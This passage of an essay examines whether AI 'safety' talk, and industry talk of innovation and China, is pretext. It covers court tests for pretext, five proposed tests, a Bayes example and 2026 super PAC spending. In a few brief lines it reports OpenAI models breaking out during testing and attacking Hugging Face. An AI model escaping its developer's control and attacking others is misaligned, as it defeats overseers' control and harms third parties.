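A better experiment would describe the same bill, with the same duties and penalties, to all participants, but call it a safety bill for half of them and a security bill for the rest. Any difference in support would come from the name. If Republicans preferred the security version and Democrats didn't mind, the governments that changed the name would have made a sensible political choice with little downside. Trump's poll on Truth Social was much less informative than this experiment would be, because he asked his own followers which of two flattering names they liked.

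### The advocates' own substitutes

People who worry about AI catastrophe started looking for other words well before governments did. Yudkowsky and some of his allies adopted "AI notkilleveryoneism" after companies began to use "safety" for a chatbot's politeness. The term is a joke, but it has a practical purpose, because nobody can stretch it to cover an offensive poem or a biased loan decision. It is also useless in a statute and too narrow for most of the laws its users support. California's SB 53, for example, covers catastrophes that fall far short of killing everyone.

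"Security" has done better than "safety", for the reasons Kyle gave. It appeals to defence officials and evokes spies and terrorists, whom no party wants to help. But the word has two drawbacks for safety advocates. It doesn't easily cover a system that fails without an attacker, as Kyle's letter shows, and governments can use it to justify secrecy and military adoption, which alarmed the AI Now Institute. People who invoke security can also still be accused of using it as a pretext. Lutnick made that accusation about "national security" in 2025, and Anthropic made it against the Defense Department in court a year later.

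Recent campaigns have tended to name themselves after a side or a remedy. The Pro-Human AI Declaration and Team Human both have "human" in their names. Team Human is a movement launched in the autumn of 2026 to demand an international agreement to slow AI down, and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe it in the same newsletter as the accord. These names help with recruiting because a trade unionist and a person who fears extinction can join for different reasons. But a legislator can learn even less from them than from "safety" about which harms a law should cover.

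Amodei and the employees who signed an open letter in July 2026 chose "pacing", which describes something a government could measure and limit, such as the time between one model and the next. Sacks liked this word no better and repeated his 2025 charge of regulatory capture. Amodei had changed only the name of the rules, and Sacks objected to a large company asking for them.

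## How can a pretext be told from a sincere concern?

Sacks responded to "pacing" as he had to "safety", so a new word doesn't remove the suspicion. His claim was about motives, which nobody can inspect directly. But people accuse each other of pretext in many fields, and judges have had to decide which facts count as evidence of it.

### What the charge has to show

Calling safety a pretext for censorship is a stronger claim than predicting that a safety rule will lead to censorship. The accuser has to show that the person invoking safety has another aim, that this aim explains their conduct better than safety does, and that they are hiding it. An official who openly states both aims may be wrong about both, but isn't using either as a pretext.

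One way to tell a pretext from a sincere concern is to imagine removing each aim in turn. If researchers proved that no AI system could help make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, a senator who wanted safety rules because of those dangers would no longer want the rules, while a senator who wanted to police speech would look for a new justification. If the courts instead made AI rules useless for policing speech, the first senator would still want the rules and the second would lose interest.

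Most people have mixed motives. Amodei may fear losing control of AI and also know that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire. If the fear alone would have made him propose a rule, it isn't a pretext, though the commercial benefit could still influence details such as where a threshold falls. A coalition can have mixed motives even if none of its members does, as with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

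People can also use a sincere belief as a pretext. Suppose an investor believes that China is close behind the United States in AI, but would oppose regulation just as firmly if China had no AI industry. If he tells Congress that he opposes regulation because of China, he misleads it about his motive, even though he believes what he says about China. So Albergotti's judgment that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it" doesn't completely answer the charge against them.

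### What a bad motive proves

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. An electrician who makes money from rewiring houses may be right that yours is about to catch fire. Even if every warning Anthropic has issued were marketing, OpenAI's models would still have broken out and attacked Hugging Face.

Motive matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Independent testers can check whether a published model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, so the developer's finances are mostly irrelevant. A bill is harder to check because its effects depend on definitions, thresholds and burdens of proof that few legislators have time to study, and a drafter can tilt each of them slightly without writing anything false. Suspicion of Anthropic is therefore a good reason to go through its draft bill line by line, as Hashim did, but it is weak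 evidence that Anthropic's models are harmless.

Sincerity proves little about the danger. A frightened researcher may have misjudged it, or may propose a rule that does nothing to reduce it.

### Redefinition and retreat

Some of the mistrust comes from how people in this dispute use words. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how a speaker can redirect what listeners approve of or fear by giving a familiar word a new meaning while keeping its emotional force. In one of his examples, people admire "culture," which they take to mean wide reading and knowledge of the arts. A speaker who tells them that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity is trying to transfer their admiration to that quality.

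Harris gave a persuasive definition in London when she took "existential", researchers' word for threats to the survival or future of humanity, and applied it to a pensioner's lost health plan. Trump's order on "woke AI" used "existential" in much the same way. Stevenson thought that people could do this without realising it. They can also do it openly, as Harris did by offering her definition in public, where listeners could reject it. But a listener who misses the change may support a policy meant for a different problem.

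The British philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a related trick in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), in which an arguer makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has left. He named it after the motte-and-bailey castle, where people lived on pleasant but exposed land, the bailey, and withdrew under attack to a cramped tower on a mound, the motte.

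The phrase "regulatory capture" makes it easy to confuse a claim about motive with a claim about costs. In October 2025 Sacks used it to accuse Anthropic of a strategy of frightening people for commercial gain. When he applied the phrase to Amodei's plan in November 2026, he supported it by saying that large companies can absorb fixed costs and small ones can't. Hardly anyone disputes that, but it isn't evidence of a strategy. Sacks may not have meant to retreat to a weaker claim, but a reader could easily think he had proved the original accusation.

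Critics suspect safety advocates of the same tactic, using "safety" to justify censoring offensive jokes and then talking about bioweapons when challenged. That complaint would be fair against an official who did both, but not against a whole field whose members disagree about what the word should cover. Yudkowsky defends the narrow sense of "safety", while Harris defends the broad one.

### How courts test stated reasons

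The leading American case on pretext in government decisions is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Internal documents undermined Ross's account. He began working on the citizenship question about a week after he took office, and nothing suggested that he was then thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but considered it his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request the data, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. Ross himself eventually approached the attorney general,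 and his staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the data. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting it.

The Court refused, by five votes to four, to accept Ross's explanation. Under the ruling, judges still may not reject a stated reason just because an official also had unstated ones, and an official may arrive with a policy in mind and then look for legal support. Ross lost because voting rights were the only reason he gave, and that reason "seems to have been contrived". The justices sent the decision back for a better explanation, without ruling that the census could never ask about citizenship.

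Justice Clarence Thomas warned in dissent that political opponents can easily stir up controversy "with accusations of pretext, deceit, and illicit motives", and that judges who credit such accusations on thin evidence will always have more of them to hear. The dispute over AI safety gives his warning some support.

*Department of Commerce* is still good law. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) when she concluded that Hegseth's security reasons for blacklisting Anthropic appeared pretextual. Officials prepared the factual case one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Their reasons also shifted. On 17 March Emil Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during a military operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government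 cited *Biden v. Texas*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court let an agency reach the conclusion its head had favoured from the start. Lin answered that that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

Judges have not settled how far the precedent applies to national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several countries after asking little more than whether they were plausibly related to security. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes that judges defer to the military's choice of its own tools, but compare the stated reason with the record when the government uses a security power to punish someone. Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic at all, so this distinction wouldn't settle every case.

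In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court used a method that required less guessing about motives. Texas had required doctors who performed abortions to have the right to admit patients to a hospital within 30 miles, and clinics to meet the building and staffing standards of surgical centres. The state said the rules protected women's health. The Court weighed the rules' health benefit against the burden they placed on patients.

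The Court found that Texas's two rules for abortion clinics had almost no benefit. Serious complications were rare, and the state's lawyer could not point to a single woman whom the hospital rule would have helped. Texas also regulated greater dangers less strictly. Childbirth was 14 times as likely as abortion to kill the patient, yet the state allowed midwives to deliver babies at home. It wholly or partly exempted about two-thirds of surgical facilities from the building standards, but no abortion clinic. The number of clinics had already fallen from about 40 to about 20, and the standards would have left seven or eight. The Court struck down both rules without having to find that any legislator had lied.

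In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the abortion precedents on which *Whole Woman's Health* rested. *Dobbs, Abortion Laws, and In Vitro Fertilization* explains that courts now ask only whether an abortion law is rationally related to a legitimate interest. Courts are similarly lenient with ordinary economic regulation, so they would rarely strike down an AI safety law for being poorly suited to its purpose, but legislators and voters can still consider how well it suits that purpose.

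### Five tests

The two cases and the history of the AI dispute suggest five questions to ask about anyone who gives safety, or anything else, as a reason.

1. Did the concern come before the interest? Ross wanted his census question before he had a reason for it. Someone who warned about AI before they could profit from the warning is harder to accuse. A late concern can still be sincere if an event prompted it.

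2. Does the speaker pay for it? After Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, it presented evidence to the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. A cost that falls more heavily on the speaker's competitors proves much less.

3. Does the rule fit the stated harm? A safety rule that leaves greater dangers alone, as the Texas rules did, needs explaining. The explanation may be a political compromise or bad drafting.

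4. Would the speaker accept a narrower rule, which deals with the stated harm but removes the suspected benefit? The Justice Department would not discuss other sources of data. Amodei, by contrast, repeatedly offered to help the Defense Department move off Claude, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded. That would have ended the "veto power" that Hegseth said Anthropic wanted.

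5. Does the position hold when the speaker's interests change? People who support a rule only while it helps them have given something away, unless the facts changed at the same time.

No answer is decisive, because an insincere speaker can sometimes afford to act like a sincere one. Bayes' rule shows how much an answer should count:

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(I\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid I)}$$

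Suppose a company seems equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 80% of sincere companies would accept an exemption for startups, but so would 40% of insincere ones. If the company accepts the exemption, the odds that it is sincere rise from even to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If insincere companies were just as likely as sincere ones to accept it, the odds would stay even.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

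Amodei's November plan would require AI companies to have outside evaluators working inside them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei as lead author, set out his concern about AI accidents in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic. He called for embedded evaluators much later, when Anthropic was already ahead of its competitors.

The plan would put Anthropic at some risk, since evaluators could find problems that delay a model or alarm the company's new shareholders. But its competitors would have to admit evaluators too, so Anthropic might not fall behind them. Amodei's willingness to accept the risk is therefore weak evidence that he is sincere.

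The rule fits the harm well. Amodei worries about models that speed up the building of their successors and models that break out during testing, as OpenAI's did. Both problems can arise before a company releases anything, when outsiders can't see them. It fits less well for small adapted models and for open-weight models, which users can change after release.

Anthropic's record on narrower rules is mixed. It endorsed SB 53, which places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but its leaked bill had the 10²⁵ threshold that Sacks attacked. Congress could run the test by limiting embedded evaluators to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold. If Anthropic still supported the rule, critics would struggle to argue that it was meant to burden startups. Similarly, a ban on considering a model's political viewpoint would test the suspicion about speech. Agreeing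 to the ban would defeat the purpose of someone who hoped to control speech, but not of someone worried about pathogens.

Anthropic's change of position is the strongest evidence for its accusers. It sought a weaker SB 1047 when it was a smaller challenger and much stronger oversight once it was a leader, although the attack on Hugging Face came in between and may also explain the change. If Anthropic lost its lead and still wanted the evaluators, that would be better evidence that its concern is sincere.

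Four of the five tests depend on who is sponsoring the proposal, so they would have to be redone for a different sponsor. For example, the representatives behind the SAFE AI Act, who want government evaluators inside the companies, have no frontier model of their own to protect. The remaining test, whether the rule fits the harm, depends only on the proposal.

### "Innovation" and the race with China

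Supporters of regulation, in turn, say that AI companies and their investors cite innovation and the race with China as a pretext for opposing rules that would cost them money. The campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections provides some evidence, because federal law required both sides to disclose much of their spending.

Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. A spokesman said it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according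 to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money isn't spent on elections. That condition may make little practical difference if the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other work and other donors' money for campaigns.

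AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, by the count Stan cites. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

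Leading the Future spent $8.1 million on a race whose winner did not oppose safety rules. The spending makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Concern for startups doesn't explain the choice of target well, because the RAISE Act was written for developers that spend heavily on frontier models, though it could still indirectly affect startups that build on those models.

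The committee also supports a "national regulatory framework," a phrase that NOTUS, a Washington news site, called an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. If the problem is that 50 states might write 50 different laws, one strict federal law would solve it as well as a lenient one. But the ten-year ban that Andreessen Horowitz supported in 2025 would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. The firm's support for the ban is better explained by a wish for fewer rules than by a wish for uniform ones.

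Andreessen has said since 2023 that he wants few rules because he expects AI to do enormous good. His firm was investing in technology startups long before that, but people tend to invest in what they believe in, so the order of events can't show whether the belief or the investments came first. His $25 million is a real cost, but his firm could earn it back many times over if its AI companies prosper. Anthropic's giving is open to the same objection. Its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February (WYSU, 2026) was roughly a day's revenue at the rate the company had reached by the end of 2025.

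Super PACs can also spend money without trying to change who wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency committees back candidates who are almost certain to win, to reward loyalty and improve their own records. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Spending on a safe candidate buys goodwill, which is useful to anyone who wants a say in the next federal AI bill, whatever their motive.

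The argument about China is harder to test with campaign money. It is a much stronger objection to some rules than to others. A law that made developers wait for approval before releasing a model could shrink the United States' lead, while a duty to publish a safety framework would hardly slow anyone down. Someone who cites China against both probably has another reason for opposing the duty to publish. Someone whose main concern is China should also support limits on chip exports, even when they hurt American sales. Anthropic supports those limits, but it doesn't sell chips, and the limits hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei also cites the race with authoritarian states when he rejects a pause, so the charge of using China as a pretext applies to him as well as to his opponents.

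Neither network hides its general aims, which weakens the charge of pretext against both, but they are less open about some of their funding. Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors and presents its campaign against stricter rules as having broad public support, according to Citation Needed, White's newsletter. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors either.

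Anthropic has also been less consistent about state laws than its giving suggested. In February it described Public First Action as opposing federal efforts to freeze the states' progress "without adequate federal safeguards". But its October draft proposed overriding state laws in exchange for federal safeguards that many of its own allies considered inadequate.
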